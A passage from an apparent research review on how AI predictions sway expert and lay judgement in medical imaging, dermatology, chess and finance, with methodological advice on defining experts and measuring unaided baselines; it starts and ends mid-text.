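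Participants saw the AI's prediction in one of four formats. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw either a heat map of the areas that most influenced the AI's prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that answer, so wrong answers also came with fluent arguments in their favour.

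The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's prediction. For doctors, it counts only the first diagnosis on their list.

| Format | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Doctors, right and wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
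| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

In every format, wrong predictions lowered laypeople's accuracy more than right predictions raised it. Their overall accuracy still rose, from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the AI was usually right. With written explanations, the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the AI had been right on about 61% of the photographs, assuming people had reacted in the same way. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions, although neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own.

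The laypeople were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 12 points more from written explanations than from heat maps, and 9 points more than from similar photographs. Readable prose seems to have persuaded them even when the explanation was weak.

The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and 33% with it. The share of their full lists that contained the right diagnosis rose more, from 16.1% to nearly 60%. The right diagnosis was in second or third place in about 5% of cases before the doctors saw the AI's prediction and in about 27% afterwards. The doctors often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion as a possibility without fully accepting it.

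When the AI was wrong, however, the doctors' accuracy changed by only 0 to 2 points across the four formats, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the errors, and describe medical expertise as a kind of firewall. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's answer against it, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible in general, but a doctor whose first diagnosis is wrong almost nine times in ten has little basis for checking the AI's answer.

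### Why the doctors had little to lose

Xu and colleagues say the two studies are not directly comparable because the tasks were so different. The difference matters most when the AI is wrong, because wrong advice can reduce accuracy only on cases a person would otherwise get right, and the doctors got very few right.

Wrong predictions lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 to 21.1 points from 69.7%, a relative drop of 21% to 30%. The same relative drop from the doctors' 11.5% would be only 2.4 to 3.5 points, which the experiment could hardly have detected. The researchers divided the 153 doctors among eight conditions, so on average about 19 doctors used each format after first giving their own diagnosis. With 2.5 wrong predictions each, they faced about 48 such cases per format, so a three-point fall would mean only one or two fewer correct answers.

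This also means that the experiment provides little evidence about the doctors' retention rate against wrong advice, which is the share of right answers they kept when the AI was wrong. A doctor working alone would get five or six of those 48 cases right, or fewer if the cases the AI got wrong were also harder than average for people.

Accuracy also doesn't capture a switch from one wrong answer to another. A doctor might look at a photograph of Lyme disease and write "psoriasis", then change her answer to pityriasis rosea because the AI suggested it. Both answers are wrong, so her accuracy would stay the same even though the AI influenced her. This couldn't happen to the laypeople, who had only two options, so any switch to a wrong answer lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues do not report how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, which would best show whether doctors resisted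 them.

The doctors didn't copy every AI answer. If they had, their first diagnosis would have been right about 80% of the time, and it was right only 33% of the time. They passed over many correct answers, but this doesn't show that they could tell which answers were wrong. Experts who were more accurate to begin with have lost much of that accuracy when the AI was wrong, as the experienced mammogram readers studied by Dratsch and colleagues did.

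To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which is a much better comparison. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether the AI was right or wrong. In their main statistical test, they counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

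Someone can meet this definition without deferring to the AI, so the measure works very badly for doctors, though fairly well for laypeople. A doctor who is right on 11.5% of cases and never sees the AI's predictions has about a 74% chance of getting wrong all of the 2.5 cases that the AI would get wrong. For a layperson who is right 69.7% of the time and faces two photographs that the AI would get wrong, the chance is only 9%.

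It could also produce the gap between doctors and students even if both groups deferred to the AI equally. If the students were right unaided on 8.5% of cases, about 80% of them would miss every case the AI got wrong. That is six points more than the doctors' 74%, though the groups would differ by only three points in unaided accuracy. The doctors may well have been more resistant to the AI than the students, but this test can't distinguish resistance from slightly better diagnostic skill.

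A similar caveat applies to a finding Zewe highlights, that the most deferential users were the worst at diagnosis without AI. Among doctors, the deferential group's unaided accuracy was 19 points lower. But one right answer on a case the AI got wrong was enough to exclude a doctor from that group, so better diagnosticians were likely to end up outside it anyway.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

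In half of the conditions, participants saw the AI's prediction together with the photograph, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the prediction hidden. Among both laypeople and doctors, final accuracy was about the same as when participants answered first and saw the prediction afterwards.

The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI came first, by an average of 8.4 points among laypeople and by 19 points among doctors who read written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in the doctors' resistance to AI influence and says that clinicians who saw the AI first became noticeably more likely to defer, but the evidence is less clear. After adjustment for the doctors' other characteristics, the 19-point difference falls to 12, and the range compatible with the data runs from 4 points lower to 29 points higher. Among doctors who saw only a prediction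 without an explanation, the order made practically no difference. None of these effects was statistically significant, and all were calculated with the same doubtful measure of deference.

Experts may still defer more to an AI when they see its answer first, and there are good reasons to expect this, but this experiment was too small to establish it for doctors. Accuracy hardly changed in the second round, when participants could no longer see the AI's prediction, which suggests that hiding the answer later does not undo its influence.

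### False labels for an invented disease

Vinas and colleagues showed doctors meaningless AI labels for how sensitive imaginary patients were to a drug. They avoided the problem of low starting accuracy by using a disease that nobody could know anything about. Their experiments had no lay group, but they closely followed an earlier pair of experiments with the general public in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025).

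In the first lay experiment, 99 internet users treated 60 patients with the same recovery rates as in the doctors' first experiment, where the drug worked equally well for everyone. Unlike in that experiment, the instructions described the labels as a patient classification without mentioning AI, and every dose came out of a budget. The budget was ample for 52 participants and looked tight for the other 47, although it was always enough to treat everyone.

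The laypeople with a tight budget gave the drug far less often to patients labelled less sensitive than to those labelled highly sensitive. Those with an ample budget treated both groups at similar rates. The doctors, who had no budget, treated patients labelled highly sensitive far more often than the others. If the ample budget is the closest match to the doctors' situation, the labels influenced doctors' treatment decisions more than laypeople's, which is the opposite of what the weak form predicts.

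This result is less striking because the two experiments differed in more than who took part. The doctors may have followed the labels more closely because the labels came from an AI. The laypeople with ample budgets had also read that there was usually money left over, which gave them a reason to treat everyone. Even so, they rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive, as the doctors did. The safest reading is that both groups believed the labels, and that the two studies can't show which group believed them more.

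In the second pair of experiments, where the drug was useless, the doctors gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. According to Vinas and colleagues, the general public had shown the same pattern.

In the experiment where the drug worked, the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100, and the doctors' average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was 51. They overrated the drug only for the "highly sensitive" patients, almost all of whom they had treated. Perhaps they could judge the drug properly when they had enough untreated patients for comparison, and the label misled them mainly by discouraging them from leaving patients untreated.

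The experiment with the useless drug counts against this. The doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. They still rated the drug 47 for these patients, when the right answer was 0. Seeing the evidence was not enough for them to rate the drug accurately, and the accurate 51 in the other experiment may be partly due to people's habit of choosing the middle of a scale when they are unsure.

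If an experiment uses an invented disease and finds that doctors and laypeople are equally influenced, that is not evidence against the weak form for diseases doctors know. The best argument for the weak form is that experts should move less because their own estimates are more accurate. A doctor's first guess about an invented disease is no better than a layperson's, so by this argument both should move equally far.

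The experiments test whether medical training gives people a general ability to notice, from patients' outcomes, that a classification is wrong. The doctors showed little sign of this ability. Vinas and colleagues point out that they tested only medical qualification, and that doctors with experience of clinical research might do better. The result is most relevant when doctors' knowledge doesn't cover the case, as with a new disease or a drug still in development. In such cases, a hospital might be especially keen to have a doctor check the AI.

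In the first experiment, the doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not follow its labels more closely. Asking experts whether they trust an AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much it influences their judgments.

### What this means for the weak and strong forms

The strong form of the assumption, that AI predictions do not move experts at all, is not credible after these experiments. The doctors studied by Xu and colleagues nearly tripled their accuracy after seeing the AI's predictions, which they could not have done if they had ignored the predictions. The doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues treated patients differently because of a label that carried no information. The national security professionals come closest to fitting the strong form, but even they discounted the AI's predictions heavily rather than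 ignoring them completely.

The weak form of the assumption has some support, but less than its popularity suggests. The best evidence is the experiment by Logg and colleagues, because everyone in it answered the same questions and saw the same advice. That advice consisted of bare numbers from an unexplained source with no track record, which is very different from a system that writes a paragraph defending its diagnosis. In medicine, Xu and colleagues write that there is no consensus on whether experience improves diagnosis with AI. Some earlier studies found that medical knowledge protected people from the AI's mistakes, and others found that it made little difference.

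Even if the weak form is true, it only compares experts and laypeople on the same question, and experts usually work on questions that are too hard for laypeople and often hard for experts too. Among participants who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, laypeople's accuracy changed by 23 points more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. For doctors, the difference was 35 points. The doctors' results depended more on the AI because their task was much harder. Anyone who had treated the laypeople's 23 points as an upper limit for doctors would have underestimated how much the doctors' accuracy depended on the AI.

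## Choosing who counts as an expert

In a study by Xu and colleagues, the primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions were experts by profession, but their accuracy without AI was closer to a beginner's. Researchers have to define what makes someone an expert before they can ask whether experts are less susceptible to AI predictions.

Researchers have identified experts by profession, skill at the exact task, years of practice, measured accuracy or self-rated ability. These criteria often go together, but not always. A heart surgeon with 25 years of practice may not have looked at a mammogram since medical school. If an experiment on mammograms counted only senior doctors as experts, it would include her and leave out a breast radiologist two years into the job, who is much more likely to notice a wrong AI prediction.

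### Profession and skill at the task

Profession is the easiest of these definitions to check, and it is the right one when a rule assigns work by profession, such as a hospital policy that a physician must review every AI diagnosis. But professions are broad. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 265 physicians on chest X-rays. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

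Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice. Some physicians were told it came from an AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy.

Among the radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, the figures were 17% and 42%, so by this measure the radiologists were clearly less susceptible. But accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice for the radiologists, and about 38 points higher for the other physicians, so by that measure the two groups were about equally susceptible.

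The two measures disagree because the radiologists were more accurate than the others with both right and wrong advice. The published figures imply that the radiologists were right about 90% of the time with right advice and 50% with wrong advice, compared with 75% and 38% for the others. The radiologists' accuracy therefore fell by slightly more percentage points, but by a slightly smaller proportion.

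The experiment also doesn't show how much of the radiologists' advantage came from resisting the advice, because nobody read the X-rays without advice. The count of physicians who gave two wrong diagnoses therefore includes people who would have been wrong anyway, a weakness it shares with Xu and colleagues' measure of deference. If radiologists reading alone would be right on 75% of such X-rays and other physicians on 55%, about 6% of radiologists and 20% of the others would get both diagnoses wrong without advice, a difference as large as the one in the experiment.

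The radiologists judged the advice better than the other physicians did, marking wrong advice down two and a half times as much when they rated its quality. Yet when the advice was wrong, half of their diagnoses were wrong too. They may have noticed some of the errors without acting on them, like the teaching experts who recognised an AI's planted errors but seldom changed their own ratings.

A study that reported results only for "physicians" would hide these differences. Across the whole sample, 34% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. That figure would have been about 30% if four fifths of the sample had been radiologists and about 39% if one fifth had been, without any individual behaving differently.

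For most questions about oversight, it is therefore better to define experts by their skill at the exact task than by their profession. To measure that skill, researchers can ask how often and how recently someone has done the task and what training they had in it, then confirm the answers with a short test without AI. Even a specialty may be too broad a category. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it.

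*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared trainees within a single specialty. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging stayed about the same. Practice at the task may have protected the advanced residents, but they were also further into their training in general. The early-stage residents chose the right category for only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI was right, so misleading AI probably didn't cause all of their errors.

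### Years of practice

Hospitals already use seniority to decide who supervises whom, so a study of supervision may well need to group people by years of practice. The best-known evidence that experience protects people from wrong AI predictions comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

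*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the most experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
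| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The moderately experienced group did only five percentage points better than the inexperienced group, so most of the evidence for the apparent protection comes from the five very experienced radiologists. Even without AI, those five might have rated the same 12 mammograms more accurately than their colleagues. The experiment could not test this because every mammogram came with a suggestion.

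*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* largely solves this last problem, because its nine readers examined the same brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Without AI, inexperienced readers judged 63% of these scans unremarkable, moderately experienced readers 60%, and very experienced readers 63%. When readers could see the AI's false marks, the figure fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and 47% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

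The three groups did about equally well without AI, so a difference in reading skill can't easily explain why they reacted so differently to it. This experiment is better evidence than the mammogram experiment that experience reduces susceptibility, but it is very small. Each group's figures come from 30 readings, with three readers reading ten scans each. The total that stayed at 63% could also include readings that changed from right to wrong, offset by others that changed from wrong to right.

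Researchers need to state how much experience they mean by "experienced", because studies set different thresholds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of ten residents, classified those with more than six months of breast imaging as more experienced. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, defined low experience as less than five years and high experience as at least ten, so all ten residents would have been in its lowest group. The review found that less experienced readers gained more from AI in several studies, but many of the experience groups it compared contained only one reader.

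Years can also be a poor measure of practice. A radiologist who has read 50 mammograms a year for 20 years has read 1,000, while a colleague who reads 5,000 a year passes that number in under three months. To test whether practice protects people from AI influence, it is better to count how many cases like those in the experiment each person has judged. Years are worth counting only when the decision at stake depends on seniority.

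### Why the largest study found no effect of experience

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who gave probabilities for 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The AI's effect varied a lot between radiologists. On a scale from 0 to 100, it reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. When the researchers split the radiologists into halves by how much the AI had helped them, the halves differed by 0.83 points.

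They then tried to use three facts about each radiologist to predict who would benefit from the AI: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest by 0.09. None of the three facts reliably predicted the benefit on its own either. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the AI was off by less than 20 points, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, and when it was off by more than 80, it increased their error by about 17.

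This contradicts the mammogram experiment less directly than it seems to. Splitting the group at six years of experience puts someone with seven years together with someone who has 25, while in the mammogram experiment most of the protection appeared in the most senior group. More importantly, Yu and colleagues measured the change in accuracy rather than susceptibility.

Suppose one patient has a disease and another does not, and the AI puts the probability of disease at 80% for both. Two radiologists each start at 50% for both patients. One moves to 70%, which is 20 points closer to the truth for the first patient and 20 points further from it for the second. The other moves to 55%, which is five points closer for the first patient and five points further for the second. The AI's average effect on accuracy is zero for both radiologists, although one moved four times as far. Experience could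 therefore make radiologists much less susceptible to the AI's influence without predicting how much they benefit from it.

### Measured accuracy

Defining experts by measured accuracy best fits the main argument for the weak form of the assumption, which is that people whose own estimates are better should change them less in response to AI. This definition requires testing people without AI on cases with known answers. In the mammogram experiment, all three groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists with a good AI switched on could hardly tell the more accurate ones from the less accurate.

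Researchers also need to measure experts' accuracy on different cases from the ones they use to measure the AI's effect. Imagine two equally good radiologists whose long-run average error is 10 points, and an AI that has no effect on either. On a set of scans read without AI, one has an average error of 12 and the other 8, purely by chance. With AI, both average 10. The AI seems to have helped a weaker radiologist and harmed a stronger one, when both have just returned to their usual level.

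Yu and colleagues show that using the same scans to measure radiologists' error without AI and their benefit from AI can be misleading. With the same scans, each extra point of error without AI seemed to go with about a third of a point more benefit from AI, a highly significant result. With separate scans, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were still generally more accurate with it.

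Some of the most detailed evidence on measured ability and advice comes from chess, although the advisers were people, not AI systems. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) showed 102 tournament players in Lebanon positions from past games and asked them to choose one of four answers for which side was ahead and by how much. Players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser was an International Master who got 75% of the positions right, and the other was a casual player who got 15% right. The researchers divided the players into a stronger and a weaker half by official rating.

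Before seeing the master's answers, the stronger players were right on 41.2% of those positions and the weaker players on 32.9%. Both groups improved by 9.6 points after seeing them. By following the master whenever this was likely to help, the stronger players could have gained about 22 points and the weaker players about 30. The weaker players therefore lost more by keeping their own answers.

Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* reports that the most able players were also the most likely to follow expert advice when it benefited them. The detailed figures support this only weakly. When players knew that the adviser was the master and disagreed with him, the stronger players adopted his answer 42.5% of the time and the weaker players 39.2%. If partial moves towards his answer are also counted, the order reverses, to 45% for the stronger players and 51.5% for the weaker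 players.

Which group looks more susceptible also depends on which positions we count. The stronger players disagreed with the master on 58% of positions and the weaker players on 67%, so the stronger players had fewer chances to switch. Across all positions, the stronger players switched to his answer on about 25% and the weaker players on about 26%. Comparisons of people with different ability should therefore count only the cases where the person and the adviser disagree. Otherwise the more able group can look less susceptible just because it already agrees with good advice more often.

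In another part of the experiment, players knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. The stronger players kept their own answer in 80% of disagreements, compared with 64% for the weaker players. This difference may have been sensible, because the two advisers were right 45% of the time on average, only slightly more often than the stronger players were alone but much more often than the weaker players were. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that either group could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know who had given it.

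*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) used real AI advice in Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and strategy. Novices followed about a third of the moves the AI recommended, while experienced players tended to disregard its advice. The advice was good enough to bring novices up to the level of experienced players, so the experienced players may have benefited from following it too. However, the study grouped players by whether they had played before, which is not the same as grouping them by skill.

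### Self-rated expertise

People's ratings of their own ability are easy to collect, and they are the right measure for questions about confidence, such as which customers are likely to ignore a financial adviser app. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, and the 115 who rated their financial skills highest counted as experts. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended an option that the participant had not chosen. When the AI had also given advice on every earlier decision, the self-described experts switched to its recommendation 38.2% of the time, while the other participants switched 73.4% of the time.

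The self-described experts' odds of switching to the AI's recommendation were only about a third of the other participants', even after adjustment for whether the first choice was good and how confident the participant was. Adjusting for the first choice matters because each decision had two good options, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other. Participants who had chosen well could therefore ignore the AI and still have a good answer. Without the adjustment, the experts' lower odds might simply reflect better first choices.

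When the AI had declined to advise on two of the earlier decisions, the self-described experts accepted 53.3% of its later recommendations and the others accepted 68.1%. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 35 percentage points to 15.

Much of the change seems to have come from experts tiring of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice went from accepting 61% to 67%. An experiment that stopped after the first few decisions would not have shown the drop in the first group. The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the mental effort of weighing every recommendation, and the experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage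 points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

In this experiment, participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to an AI that sometimes declined. Their measured accuracy did not, so self-rated expertise was not a proxy for ability.

Self-ratings can also leave out people who know the subject well. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) scored four agriculture and food professionals from 0 to 5 on their knowledge of predictive modelling, using their self-ratings, backgrounds and use of technical terms in an interview. Two of them rated themselves at 2 and 2.75 but scored at least 4.5 on the other two measures. Both met the required average of more than 3.5, but self-ratings alone would have excluded them. All four had similar expertise overall, but only two trusted the model they were shown.

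Self-ratings are even harder to interpret when there is no right answer to check them against. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose shares that people could reasonably put in any order. Only nine participants rated themselves "expert" investors, so to get large enough groups, the researchers combined them with the "advanced" investors and compared these 88 people with the 152 who chose "beginner" or "intermediate". Everyone had invested in shares before, so even the less experienced group were not complete laypeople. The advanced and expert group moved less towards the AI, but with no correct ranking, the study can't show that they were right to resist.

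*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) found little or no relationship between how much people said they knew about medicine or computing and how far they moved towards an AI's verdict. The 300 online participants rated how true ten health statements were, saw the AI's verdicts, half of which were wrong, and rated the statements again. Between about 40% and 90% of people moved towards the AI, depending on the statement and the kind of explanation.

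But very few of the participants described themselves as experts, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain the result. If a sample contained ten experts and 70% of them changed their judgment of a statement, the true figure for such experts could easily be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. With so few experts, the study could detect only a very large difference between them and everyone else.

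### Matching the expert group to the conclusion

The best rule is to define experts the same way the conclusion will. A hospital that wants to know whether its emergency doctors can check an X-ray AI at night should test emergency doctors, even though radiologists would probably do better. A researcher who wants to know whether knowledge protects people from AI errors should group participants by their accuracy without AI, measured on separate cases. If a proposed regulation would require reviewers to have ten years of experience, the experiment should compare people who have at least ten years with people who have less. None of these definitions is good enough for decisions about particular people. For those decisions, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on cases like those they will see at work.

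Researchers should choose their definition of an expert, and any cut-off it uses, before they see the results. If expertise makes no difference and they test five unrelated definitions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Definitions usually overlap, which lowers this figure, but trying several cut-offs for each one raises it.

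Recording the other kinds of expertise as well helps readers decide whether the result applies to them. A useful report would give participants' professions, practice at the exact task, years of experience, accuracy without AI and self-ratings, and the number of people in each group. It would also separate results for right and wrong advice. A reader who knows only that "experts" followed 40% of an AI's recommendations can't tell whether those experts were careful, stubborn or new to the task.

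Most mistakes come from measuring one kind of expertise and drawing a conclusion about another. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* suggests that its results probably extend to qualified professionals, because they too tend to be confident in their judgement. That may be true, but professionals also know more than confident amateurs, and the experiment couldn't test what difference that knowledge makes. Conversely, comparisons within a profession can't show how experts compare with laypeople. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, for example, even the inexperienced readers were radiologists.

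Neither of two findings about different groups shows that the people who reject the most AI advice are the best at spotting errors. People who called themselves experts accepted less advice, but they were confident members of the public who received only good advice. The finding that very experienced radiologists were misled by fewer wrong suggestions comes from a separate group of five senior radiologists. It is tempting but mistaken to combine these findings and conclude that experts accept less advice because they can see when it is wrong.

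## Getting human judgements that the AI has not influenced

Researchers need a baseline of what their experts would have said without AI. They also need reference answers, which they treat as correct when they score the people and the AI. Experts often supply both. If the AI has influenced the baseline, its effect on the experts will usually look smaller than it is. If it has influenced the reference answers, the AI will look more accurate than it is, and experts who copied its mistakes may be scored as right.

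Researchers can easily hide the AI from a control group but forget that it may also have influenced the answers used for scoring. For example, they might score everyone against hospital records that doctors wrote with the AI's answer on the screen.

### Three ways to obtain a baseline

The simplest method is to divide experts into two groups at random and show the AI's predictions to only one group. Nobody has to forget an AI answer or reconsider an earlier one, and the group with AI can use it as they would at work. The method works if the two groups would have performed equally well without AI. Random assignment makes that true on average, but experts are expensive and the groups are often small. Suppose radiologists' unaided accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points between individuals. With 100 people in each group, the groups will typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance.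 With ten in each group, the typical difference is 4.5 points, and about one experiment in 20 will start with a gap of nine points or more.

Comparing separate groups also gives only averages. It can show that radiologists with AI did worse than those without it on cases the AI got wrong, but not which radiologists abandoned a right answer.

The standard advice experiment, in which each expert judges a case and then sees the AI's prediction, provides a baseline for every expert and case. It works only if the expert's first answer is the one she would have given if no AI prediction were coming, and if a second look alone would not have changed it. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies that test software for marking abnormalities on medical images, warns that the expert gets extra time on each case and may "undercall" her first reading, which means reporting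 less than she would if it were final.

Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 tumours. When she knows she will see the AI's marks afterwards, she reports only 72 at first, then 85 once she has seen them. Comparing these two reports suggests that the AI helped her find 13 more tumours, but the true gain over working alone is five. There is some evidence that expecting AI help lowers performance in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which physicians' detection was significantly worse when they expected AI support.

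The FDA suggests withholding the AI's output on some randomly chosen cases and telling the reader which ones only after she has answered. Any first answer might then be her final one, so she has a reason to take it seriously. This probably works better if the share of such cases is large, because a reader who gets the AI's help on 19 cases out of 20 can still expect it.

Experts may change an answer just because they look at a case again, so researchers can ask them to reconsider some cases without AI. If experts change 8% of their answers after looking again alone and 20% after seeing the AI's prediction, only the extra 12 percentage points are evidence of AI influence.

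In a crossover design, the same experts judge the same cases with and without AI in separate sessions. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions so that experts forget the images. Agarwal and colleagues used a minimum of two weeks with their radiologists. In the first session, experts see half of the cases with AI and half without, and in the second session each case switches to the other condition. If practice makes everyone three points more accurate by the second session, both conditions gain equally, so the improvement doesn't affect the comparison between them.

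People don't always give the same answer to the same case twice, and this inconsistency does not fully cancel out. Suppose a reader working alone correctly judges 20 scans that the AI gets wrong. She would get two wrong if she read them alone again a month later, but she gets six wrong when she reads them with the AI. Her measured retention rate against wrong advice is 70%, but without AI influence it would have been 90%, not 100%. Researchers can find this baseline only if they have experts read some cases twice without AI.

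A crossover also fails if using AI changes how people work without it. Readers in the FDA's version use AI for half of the cases in each session, so they do most of their unaided readings after they have started using it. If they have learned from it what to look for, or have begun to look less carefully, their baseline has changed. Swapping the order of the cases doesn't remove this effect.

Reviewers can assess comparisons of assisted and unassisted reading with a checklist called QUADAS-C. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, its questions include how researchers allocated cases to the two conditions and whether each reading was blind to the other. When an expert judges a case and then immediately sees the AI's answer, the second reading can't be blind to the first. This is deliberate, because the experiment measures how she revises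 her answer.

### Committing to an answer changes the influence

A person who has recorded an answer may be less willing to change it than someone who is still deciding. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions with each X-ray. The other eight judged all 33 findings on their own first, then saw the AI's predictions and could revise their answers.

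The table compares the two groups' final answers. The accuracy figures cover only findings on which radiologists would normally agree, because those have the most reliable reference answers.

| | Saw AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

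Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the other group, so answering first did not make them noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's predictions later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that had initially disagreed with the AI. In 47 of those changes, the radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged 11% of all findings, so this group judged about 1,160 flagged findings, and the changes raised the share they reported from 61% to 65%. The researchers had no individual baseline for the radiologists who saw the AI at once. If those radiologists would also have reported 61% without it, the AI raised their share by ten points, about two and a half times as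 much as it raised the first group's.

That ratio is only a rough estimate. The groups were so small that the difference between 71% and 65% could be due to chance, as could the difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong. The software may also have discouraged revision, because it set all 33 answers to "no" by default and a radiologist who wanted to change one had to go back into a list she had just finished. The physicians who diagnosed skin conditions for Xu and colleagues revised much more freely after committing to an answer, and their final accuracy was about the same whether their own answer or the AI's came first.

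An experiment in which people answer first may not measure the influence of a system that shows its prediction immediately. If a hospital's software displays the AI's answer with the image, separate groups or a crossover will represent it better. The standard advice experiment matches practice in hospitals that require doctors to record an opinion before they see the AI's.

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated influence with a method that doesn't need unaided readings. The software put a red triangle beside a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. A finding at 59% is much like one at 61%, so if radiologists report the second far more often, the triangle is probably the reason. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and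 40%, a jump of 15 points.

Some of each jump may come from real differences between the findings, especially among the radiologists who revised few answers. The 13-point gap between the two jumps is therefore better evidence than either jump alone. The method measures only the effect of the triangle, because radiologists could see the AI's confidence on both sides of the threshold.

### When the control group gets AI advice anyway

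A control group is a baseline only if its members work without AI. A radiologist without access to the study's software may still describe a puzzling scan to a chatbot on her phone.

Suppose that AI advice changes experts' answers by 20 points and that everyone in the AI group sees it. If 30% of the control group gets equivalent advice from somewhere else, the control group's answers also change by 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. The researchers compare the two groups and measure an influence of 14. More generally,

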